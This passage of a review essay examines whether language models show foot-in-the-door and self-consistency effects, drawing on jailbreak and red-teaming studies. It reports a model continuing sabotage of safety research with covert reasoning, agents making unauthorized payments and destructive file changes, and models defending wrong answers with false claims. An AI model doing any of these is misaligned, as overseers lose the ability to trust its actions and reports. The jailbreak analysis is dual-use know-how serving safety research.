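| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | 2.0% |

The last column comes from a second comparison, in which the direct rates were within about two points of those shown here.

### A harmless answer

Answering a harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points when the models were pooled. The drop was statistically significant in seven. The other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, already complied so rarely that their compliance could not fall much.

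In people, a trivial first request like this would count as a foot in the door. The men in Brittany who had answered "no" to eight dull survey questions agreed to the longer survey twice as often as the control group. The language-model result is the opposite, and it is also hard to reconcile with the explanation based on context length, since refusals became more common when the context grew slightly.

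The inference account can explain this result. An assistant that has just given neutral facts about funeral providers looks like a speaker who keeps to facts and would not name the least honest one. But nobody predicted this, and the same account could also have explained the opposite result, by saying that the first answer made the assistant look willing to help.

The drop also seems to depend on the kind of request. Jordan ran the same conditions on public benchmark requests that six of the models sometimes refused. For these requests, most of which were for something usable, such as instructions or code, asking a harmless question first made no difference or slightly increased compliance. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reports something similar for plainly harmful requests. An internal signal associated with refusal was active for 93.0% of the requests when they stood alone and for 89.5% when the model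 had first answered a harmless question on the same topic. The signal is not itself a refusal, but the small difference suggests that one innocent exchange barely affects how a model treats a clearly harmful request.

### When a refusal helps

Refusing the larger version of a request made four of Anthropic's models more likely to comply with the smaller one. The effect was largest on Opus 5, whose compliance rate more than doubled. Refusing first made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to comply, and made no reliable difference on GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash.

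Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied about equally often when asked directly, so different baseline rates don't explain the split. Different requests don't explain it either, because the same opening made Opus 5 more compliant and Gemini 3.1 Pro less compliant on 29 of the 60 requests, and made both more compliant on only two. Capability also doesn't explain it, since the largest OpenAI and Google models in the test both became less compliant.

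The headline figure for Opus 5 combines conversations in which the model backed down from a refusal with others in which it had already given most of what the user wanted. Both judges counted only 57.5% of its first replies as outright refusals, and of 15 that Jordan read himself, four supplied the whole ranking. Opus 5 complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal, compared with at least 97% after any other first reply.

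Comparing the 42.3% with the direct rate of 29.3% would understate the effect of refusing, because the requests Opus 5 refuses most firmly are also the ones it is least likely to grant. When Jordan kept only the outright refusals and compared comparable requests, the gain was 27 to 34 points, depending on how he weighted the conversations. Keeping only refusals creates the opposite bias to dropping the refusers. Like Freedman and Fraser, Jordan bases his main result on every conversation, but the effect on Opus 5 appears in both analyses.

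Comparing related and unrelated opening requests isolates the effect of retreating from a larger request to a smaller one. On all nine models, compliance was higher when the refused request was a larger version of the final one than when it was unrelated, and the difference was significant on seven. Haiku 4.5 became less compliant after either refusal, but it was 12.3 points more compliant after the related one than after the unrelated one. Refusing an extreme request on another topic raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and 10.7 on Opus 4.5, made no reliable difference on Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and lowered compliance by 12 to 31 points on the other five models.

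This is the only respect in which every model resembled people, who also respond to a requester's concession. The models differed in how a refusal itself affected the next reply. In most of them, one refusal made another more likely, as both commitment and inference would predict. In the two Opus models, it made another less likely, which neither account explains without further assumptions. Jordan suggests that refusing an extreme request may make a modest one look reasonable by comparison. This would be perceptual contrast, one of the explanations psychologists have considered for people's behavior.

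### How far a refusal reaches

Jordan's own explanation is that a model continues the policy stated in its previous turn, so a refusal's effect on the next reply depends on how much the refusal covered. For example, a model can decline to call a ranking objectively correct and then offer an opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write a set of instructions, it has in effect declined to write a shorter set too.

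The models' reasons for refusing are consistent with this. Jordan had two coding agents read the reasons given for declining the opinion requests. Both judged that 53 of the 60 reasons were that the model would only be guessing, and that none were that giving the answer would be wrong. On the benchmark requests, where most refusals concerned usable material, retreating to a smaller version produced no significant gain on any model. Opus 5 gained 36.5 points on the opinion requests but fell 13.3 points on the benchmark requests, although with only 30 benchmark requests that drop could be chance.

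In another test, Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable material and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. The test had no earlier turns, so it doesn't bear directly on whether models keep answering or refusing as they did in the previous turn. It does show that what a request asks for can matter much more than anything said before it.

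The explanation doesn't fully account for the most surprising results. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the same openings and later modest requests as Opus 5, yet its compliance fell almost to zero. Perhaps its refusals are worded more broadly, but Jordan didn't measure that. He found that Opus 5 ended its first reply with an offer of something else in 90.1% of conversations and Haiku 4.5 in 66.2%, and that an offer covering the smaller request predicted success. The association disappeared once he accounted for what was being requested and whether the model had really refused the larger request. He proposes planting the same refusal with and without such an offer to test whether the wording itself has an effect.

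He had also planned a sharper test. If the explanation is right, the technique should work on requests that a model declines because it would be guessing, but not on requests it declines as wrong. He could not make the comparison because none of the 60 requests fell into the second group.

The experiment covers one family of English requests, written largely by GPT-5.6 sol and chosen for their effect on Opus 5. Eight of the nine models can change without notice, so the figures may not hold after August 2026. The results also provide little direct evidence about jailbreaks, because a negative opinion about an airline is not dangerous information. On the requests closest to a jailbreak, an earlier refusal by the model did not help the user.

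### Why an easier request had the opposite effect

In the commitment experiment by Meincke and colleagues, an earlier compliant answer sharply raised compliance. Jordan, whose own experiment included all three of their models, reports their results for each one. The share of replies that were not refusals rose by 33 percentage points on GPT-5 mini and from 26.2% to 86.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. It rose by only 15.9 points on Haiku 4.5, but the averages for the three models imply that Haiku started at about 82%, so it could not have gained much more. In Jordan's experiment, all three models complied less after a harmless question, and Haiku 4.5 almost stopped complying.

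Differences in method could contribute to these opposite results. Meincke and colleagues used a scripted first answer, counted partial answers as compliance, and had GPT-5 mini grade the replies, including its own. Jordan let each model write its own first answer and required two judges from other companies to agree. These differences might change the size of an effect, but they are unlikely to turn a rise of 33 points on GPT-5 mini into a fall of 34.5.

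The content of the first answer is a better explanation. If a model tends to go on as it began, an assistant that has explained how to make one regulated substance would comply with the next request, because it has already done what that request asks for. Listing the services of advertising agencies would lead to another neutral reply, because the assistant has not criticised anyone. The insult results for GPT-4o mini fit this pattern, since a milder insult was the only earlier exchange that raised compliance.

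Jordan did not test opening with a request for milder criticism, which would be the closest equivalent of a foot in the door for this kind of request. If that opening raised compliance on the same models and requests for which a factual question lowered it, the likely cause would be the similarity between the first request and the second.

People seem to need less similarity between the earlier and later requests, since even an unrelated petition made Freedman and Fraser's residents more willing to accept the road-safety sign. In these experiments, helping once did not make the models more compliant in general, and the effect was similarly limited in Claude 2.0 when its many-shot examples all came from one category.

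### Refusals that stay in the conversation

A model's refusal remains in the context for the rest of the conversation, and conversations that begin with one tend to stay safe. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) had an automated user hold five-turn conversations with six models in seven languages. At least one unsafe reply appeared in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.64% of the conversations that began with a refusal. Since 29% of conversations began with a refusal, these figures imply a rate of about 74% for the rest.

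Singhania and colleagues attribute the difference to the refusal still being in the context. Their data can't establish this, because nobody assigned the refusals at random. Models refuse blunt and serious questions more often, and a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse its variants. Models refused 49.2% of the opening requests in a collection of direct questions from a public benchmark, compared with 11.6% in a collection written by experienced testers.

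The counting method also exaggerates the gap. A conversation counts as a failure if any of its five replies is unsafe, including the first. In English, the first reply was unsafe in 23.6% of conversations. These conversations count toward the overall failure rate, but they can't be among those that opened with a refusal.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the history and keep the final request the same. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted a refusal at different points in conversations that had led a model to comply. Compliance fell wherever they put the refusal, and fell most when it came late or replaced the opening. The strong effect of a late refusal agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for many-shot prompts.

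The results on Jordan's benchmark requests support the same conclusion. For every model with at least 20 such requests, refusing an unrelated request made the model more likely to refuse the next one. That includes Opus 5, whose compliance fell by about 17 points on these requests but rose by about 17 on the opinion requests. The Opus models' unusual response may therefore be limited to questions they are nearly willing to answer.

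A tendency to repeat the last reply would explain why models keep refusing after a refusal and keep complying after they have complied. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes such a tendency on ordinary tasks, where a model's final answer stays about as close to its previous reply when the earlier conversation was misleading as when it was sound.

### Do the steps have to be gradual?

Many-shot examples come in random order and at full severity, so they affected Claude 2.0 without any escalation. Escalating conversations might still work for a different reason. Their high success rates have encouraged the view that they get past refusal because the steps are small.

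Those rates are hard to interpret. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five published attacks, including one named after the foot-in-the-door technique, and found that limiting the number of turns and retries, or changing the judge, altered the ranking substantially. A conversation of several turns gives a user several chances. Suppose that every reply has a 23.6% chance of being unsafe, the English rate for first replies in the study by Singhania and colleagues, and that the turns don't influence one another. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in five is then

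1 − (1 − 0.236)^5 ≈ 74%.

The observed rate was 40.9%. The calculation gives too high a figure, because some questions get a refusal every time. Even so, it shows that a rise over five turns is not by itself evidence that earlier turns weaken later refusals.

Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison on Llama 3 8B by removing the history, so that the model received each request on its own. The rate of safety failures fell by 25.5 points from 94%, a larger drop than after any other change they made. Repeated single attempts still succeeded more than two thirds of the time, so most of the success did not depend on the history.

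They also found that compliance dropped substantially when they shuffled the earlier turns and kept the final request. This suggests that some kind of progression increases compliance, but a shuffled conversation is also less coherent, and the incoherence may have caused the drop.

In Li and colleagues' measurements of the model's internal activity, the shift away from refusal looks abrupt. A number that tracks refusal was 2.35 for the direct request, 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third, so about 94% of the fall came with the first turn. They conclude that the opening moves the model out of the region associated with refusal and that later turns keep it there. They reject the idea that a jailbreak must wear down refusal gradually to succeed.

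Order may matter less for behaviour such as tone of voice, which can build up in any order, than for requests that refer back to one another. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) studies companion-style conversations, in which a chatbot can take up a stance that encourages dependence. It finds that this stance persists after the prompt that established it is gone, reaches its full strength within about six turns, and does not depend on the order of those turns. The simple inference formula also predicts that order won't matter, because it multiplies the evidence from each turn.

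Separate turns may not be necessary. *M2S* (2025) converted successful jailbreak conversations into single prompts and found that these often worked as well as the originals or better. With a single prompt, the model has not agreed to anything earlier, so neither commitment nor a run of compliant replies can be essential to these attacks. However, the conversion also changed the format, which may have made the prompts more effective.

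An average advantage for longer conversations can also come mostly from one type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make unauthorized payments. Across six categories of attack, the agents made 10 such payments in the single-turn tests and 130 in a similar number of multi-turn tests. One category accounted for 112 of the 130, and the extra turns made little difference in the others. The study counts completed payments rather than refusals, but other reported averages could also depend heavily on one type of attack.

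Few experiments vary the size of the steps while holding the rest constant. *SoK* (2026) fixed the end point and the number of steps, and found that how the increase was spread over them mattered more for some models than for others. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) gave office agents a series of harmless file edits followed by a risky one. The agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, 92.9%. Agents failed whether the risk came slowly, suddenly or early, and the worst pattern depended on the model.

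*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental-health conversations, gives the clearest statement that small steps make refusal less likely. In pilot tests, models tended to refuse an extreme request at the start, while breaches came later, in conversations that built up slowly. The researchers then used only gradual conversations, so they never compared them with sudden requests. The human evidence is better on this point because Welsh and colleagues compared gradual with sudden temptation and found that people cheated more when it grew gradually.

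## Whether a language model is pulled towards consistency with itself

The psychological theories of the foot-in-the-door effect all require the first act to be the person's own, and most require the person to have chosen it freely. If a language model works similarly, an earlier compliant answer should influence it more when the model wrote the answer itself than when someone else did, and more when it could have refused. Most jailbreak experiments can't test this, because they only compare conversations that contain earlier compliance with conversations that don't.

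### Three things called consistency

Continuation means that the next reply resembles the earlier text, whoever wrote it. Jordan's proposal that a model carries on the policy of its previous turn requires only continuation. Ownership bias means holding to an answer more firmly because it appears to be one's own. Attitude change means revising an opinion to fit something one has done, as when the students who lied for $1 then rated the dull tasks as enjoyable.

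All three make a reply resemble the one before it, so telling them apart takes different experiments.

| Kind of consistency | What the experimenter keeps the same | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The final request | What the earlier text contains |
| Ownership bias | The earlier answer | Who appears to have given it |
| Attitude change | The earlier act | Whether the model seemed free to refuse, before asking for its opinion |

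### Escalating conversations without the assistant's label

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, examines five escalating conversations that had succeeded against Llama 3 8B and against a version with extra training to resist jailbreaks. The researchers trained a classifier to use the model's internal activity to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. The classifier was right on more than 99% of single exchanges it had not seen before.

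They then gave the model the same final harmful reply with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The classifier labelled less of the reply harmful as they included more earlier turns. The largest drop usually came when they added just one earlier exchange.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that the earlier replies appeared to be the model's own. They removed the markers that assign text to the assistant and presented the whole history as one user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the model generally still complied. They conclude that models do not give assistant messages more weight than user text with the same content.

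This favours continuation over ownership bias, but the model may still have recognised the assistant's part from its content, as may also have happened when Anil's team swapped the speaker labels. Five conversations with one small model are also limited evidence about models in general.

### Misconduct already in the transcript

Some developers and outside evaluators now test whether a model continues misconduct already in its own transcript. Anthropic reports one such test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Outside testers put the model in the role of an AI research agent partway through a task, and the transcript showed that the agent had already taken small steps to compromise safety research.

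When a transcript already contained sabotage, an early version of Mythos Preview actively continued it in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the transcript contained no earlier sabotage, testers never saw Mythos Preview start any. Earlier misconduct therefore seems to make further misconduct more likely, though even the early version usually did not continue the sabotage.

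In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output was inconsistent with its written reasoning, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The testers took this as a sign of covert behaviour. They also found that all three models could often distinguish such tests from real use when asked, so the rates may not hold in real use. Anthropic considers the problem a fairly narrow weakness. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 later reported that the model was slightly more susceptible to scripted text than Sonnet 4.6.

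In a related test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each session off just before that action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 choose what to do next. Both acted destructively less than half the time. How much they differed depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions, so a model may react differently to another model's work than to its own.

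Neither test included a version in which the transcript attributed the earlier actions to a different agent. The sabotage results are therefore evidence that a model can continue earlier misconduct, but they do not show whether it is more likely to do so when it takes that misconduct to be its own.

### Keeping an answer because it is one's own

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a better test of ownership bias in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. People remember what they have just answered, but an experimenter can delete a model's answer and ask again. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed it advice from a second, fictitious model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and asked for a final answer. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the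 conditions, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first. Figures in every row except the second are averages over the types of advice.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
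| Real cities, contradictory advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Gemma changed its answer much less often when it could see that answer, and never when the advice was also blank. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. The software had picked the answer at random according to Gemma's probabilities, so a model that was 70% confident in an option should still be 70% confident after seeing it picked.

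In the last row, which is the most important, the effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Continuation alone can't easily explain this, because an answer was visible either way. The effect wasn't a sensible use of the information either, since another model's agreement would have been a better reason for Gemma to keep an answer than seeing its own.

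Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was simply copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. Its final answer evidently still depended on the question, but it kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time, perhaps partly because the advice it received sometimes supported that answer.

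Older work on models that defend their mistakes did not separate continuation from ownership bias as clearly. In 2023, Muru Zhang and others found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims, many of which the models could identify as false in a separate conversation. Either continuation or ownership bias could produce this behaviour.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute their result to a drive for self-consistency, but the inference account predicts it too. People usually repeat an answer they have given, and somebody else's answer is weaker evidence of what they will say. A model that predicts a speaker's next line would therefore show an ownership bias even without any pressure to be consistent.

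The bias was also easy to overcome. Suppose that a model is 80% confident in one option, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%.

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contradictory advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule requires. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch answers. It hardly overreacted to advice that agreed with it. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. A user who argues with an earlier answer may therefore influence the model more than the answer itself does.

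GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. But these were factual questions with no reason to refuse, so the result doesn't show that a model is more likely to grant a harmful request because it believes it granted an earlier one.

### Words put in the model's mouth

An ownership bias can affect genuine replies differently from scripted ones only if the model can tell them apart. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that models have some ability to do this. When he scripted the out-of-place word "bread" as a model's reply, the model described the reply as an accident. But when he also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity at a point before the scripted reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

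This suggests that a model judges whether it wrote a reply partly by what it was about to say and partly by how the reply reads. It could therefore mistake a scripted reply for its own if it might well have given that reply. Harmful replies might also seem more like the model's own as a many-shot prompt grows, because each one makes the next more probable.

Models may also be limited in what they can detect about their own activity. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated another of Lindsey's tests in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Lindsey had added a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. Large open models could detect that something unusual had happened, but they could not reliably identify the concept and tended to guess common, concrete ones.

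In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how models treat text that someone else has written into their output. They used trivial preferences, such as tea over coffee, because a model might reject harmful text for its content without noticing that someone else wrote it. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. Then they wrote the opposite preference into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

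In the test closest to a foot-in-the-door experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 was given a complete earlier reply stating a preference that somebody else had written for it, and the user then asked for a final answer. The model returned to its usual preference about a third of the time, mostly without identifying the scripted reply as written by someone else. The rest of the time, it kept to the scripted preference. The researchers did not also test the same reply attributed to another speaker, so this could be either continuation or ownership bias.

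When asked directly whether the text was its own, Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of the contrary scripts as not its own, depending on where the script appeared, and it never denied writing text that it had written. More help, such as a warning or room to reason, often improved models' results. The best result for Opus 4.5 was 95%, on scripted reasoning.

If earlier text influenced models because they took it as their own, models that are better at recognising scripts should follow them less. Across models and types of script, recognising a script and following it were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08). A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model recognised the script, and a mismatch with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it followed the script. When the script supplied the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 followed it and later said the text was not its own in 28% of cases.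 But the researchers asked about authorship only afterwards, so the model may not have used that knowledge while answering.

Wang and colleagues also tested transcripts that contained serious misconduct, and Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns in 88% of them. This may not reflect good recognition, because the researchers had no transcripts in which the model itself had misbehaved so badly and so couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own conduct. On ordinary programming tasks, some models claimed successful work as their own more readily than failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successes. Hidden formatting tags left by the testing software also influenced the answers.

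The researchers replaced one of the assistant's turns in each conversation, and Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at identifying the replacement when asked. If the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

### An essay about Vladimir Putin

The main evidence for attitude change comes from Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had GPT-4o write an essay praising Vladimir Putin, one criticising him or, as a control, one about the normal distribution. They then asked it four questions about the quality of Putin's leadership, telling it to ignore the essay and give its true view based on its broad knowledge.

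In the first study, with 50 conversations per essay, GPT-4o's ratings moved about one standard deviation towards whichever essay it had written. The researchers recognised that this could be what they call a context window effect, in which favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. This is the same explanation as continuation, and critics of the finding have favoured it too.

Their second study therefore varied whether GPT-4o had a free choice, a factor that matters to people. In half of the 900 conversations, they told it that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they ordered it to write a particular one. The table gives the average rating in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable to Putin.

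| Essay | Ordered | Apparently free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticising Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Apparent choice widened the gap between praise and criticism from 1.76 to 2.32 standard deviations, a statistically reliable difference. Better essays don't seem to explain it. Claude 3.5 rated the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin, and adjusting for its ratings left the effect of choice almost unchanged.

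However, about three quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o was given no choice. People who act under orders usually change their attitudes little, so most of GPT-4o's shift doesn't follow the human pattern. Lehr and colleagues accept that context window effects may explain the shift that occurred without a choice, but argue that these effects should be the same when there is a choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional counterpart of a human self, but leave open how closely the mechanism resembles ours.

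That conclusion goes further than the data. Someone who chooses to praise Putin is more likely to admire him than someone who does so under orders, and anyone reading the conversation could infer this. A model that infers its role from the transcript should therefore also react to apparent choice. Bem made the same argument about people when he showed that outside observers could reproduce the $1 result. An equivalent test would give GPT-4o an essay by another writer, say whether that writer had a choice, and ask it to predict the writer's ratings. If choice affected those predictions as much as it affected GPT-4o's own ratings, the effect would be poor evidence that the model has a self.

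The two instructions were also worded differently, which could have affected the ratings by itself. Measured in standard deviations, the effects are larger than those in human studies, but this comparison is misleading because repeated runs of one model may vary much less than different people do, which would make the same shift look larger.

Both studies also collected the ratings while the essay was still in the context, so the ratings are not evidence of a lasting attitude.

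### When there is an outside reason

Orders and payment both give people an outside reason for what they did, and weaken the effect in humans. In Lehr's experiment, an order made GPT-4o's shift about a quarter smaller. Research on training has a more striking parallel.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on replies that contain bad behaviour, such as code that passes the tests provided but fails on any other input. When the training prompts explicitly requested such code, the model was less likely to produce it later without being asked. Prompts worked better if they had elicited the behaviour more strongly before training.

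This fits Bem's rule about outside reasons, since a stronger reason for the bad code should leave less to infer about character. But another explanation involves no such inference. Training changes the weights most when the target reply is improbable. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the push towards that word is proportional to 1 − *p*. A prompt that requests the behaviour makes the reply more likely, so the model has less to learn from it. For example, if the prompt raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.8, 1 − *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

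The technique can also leave the behaviour tied to particular prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, with a system prompt telling them to be malicious, still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. According to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), restoring the training instruction, or something close to it, can bring the bad behaviour back. In such cases the models have evidently learned both the behaviour and conditions for showing it.

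The parallel with payment is therefore suggestive, but it provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because inoculation works on changes to the weights and a jailbreak doesn't change them. To test the effect of outside justification within a conversation, an experimenter could give the assistant a good reason for its earlier compliance, withdraw that reason, and then make the final request. The reason should weaken the effect of the earlier answers if the model infers the assistant's character from them, but should make little difference if the model only continues the pattern.

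Only continuation is established among the three kinds of consistency. Ownership bias has good support from one set of experiments on factual questions, mostly with a small model, but those experiments did not involve refusal. GPT-4o's stated opinions shift after it writes an essay, and shift further when it seems to have had a choice. This does not establish attitude change, because a model that only predicted what the essay's writer would say next could give the same ratings.
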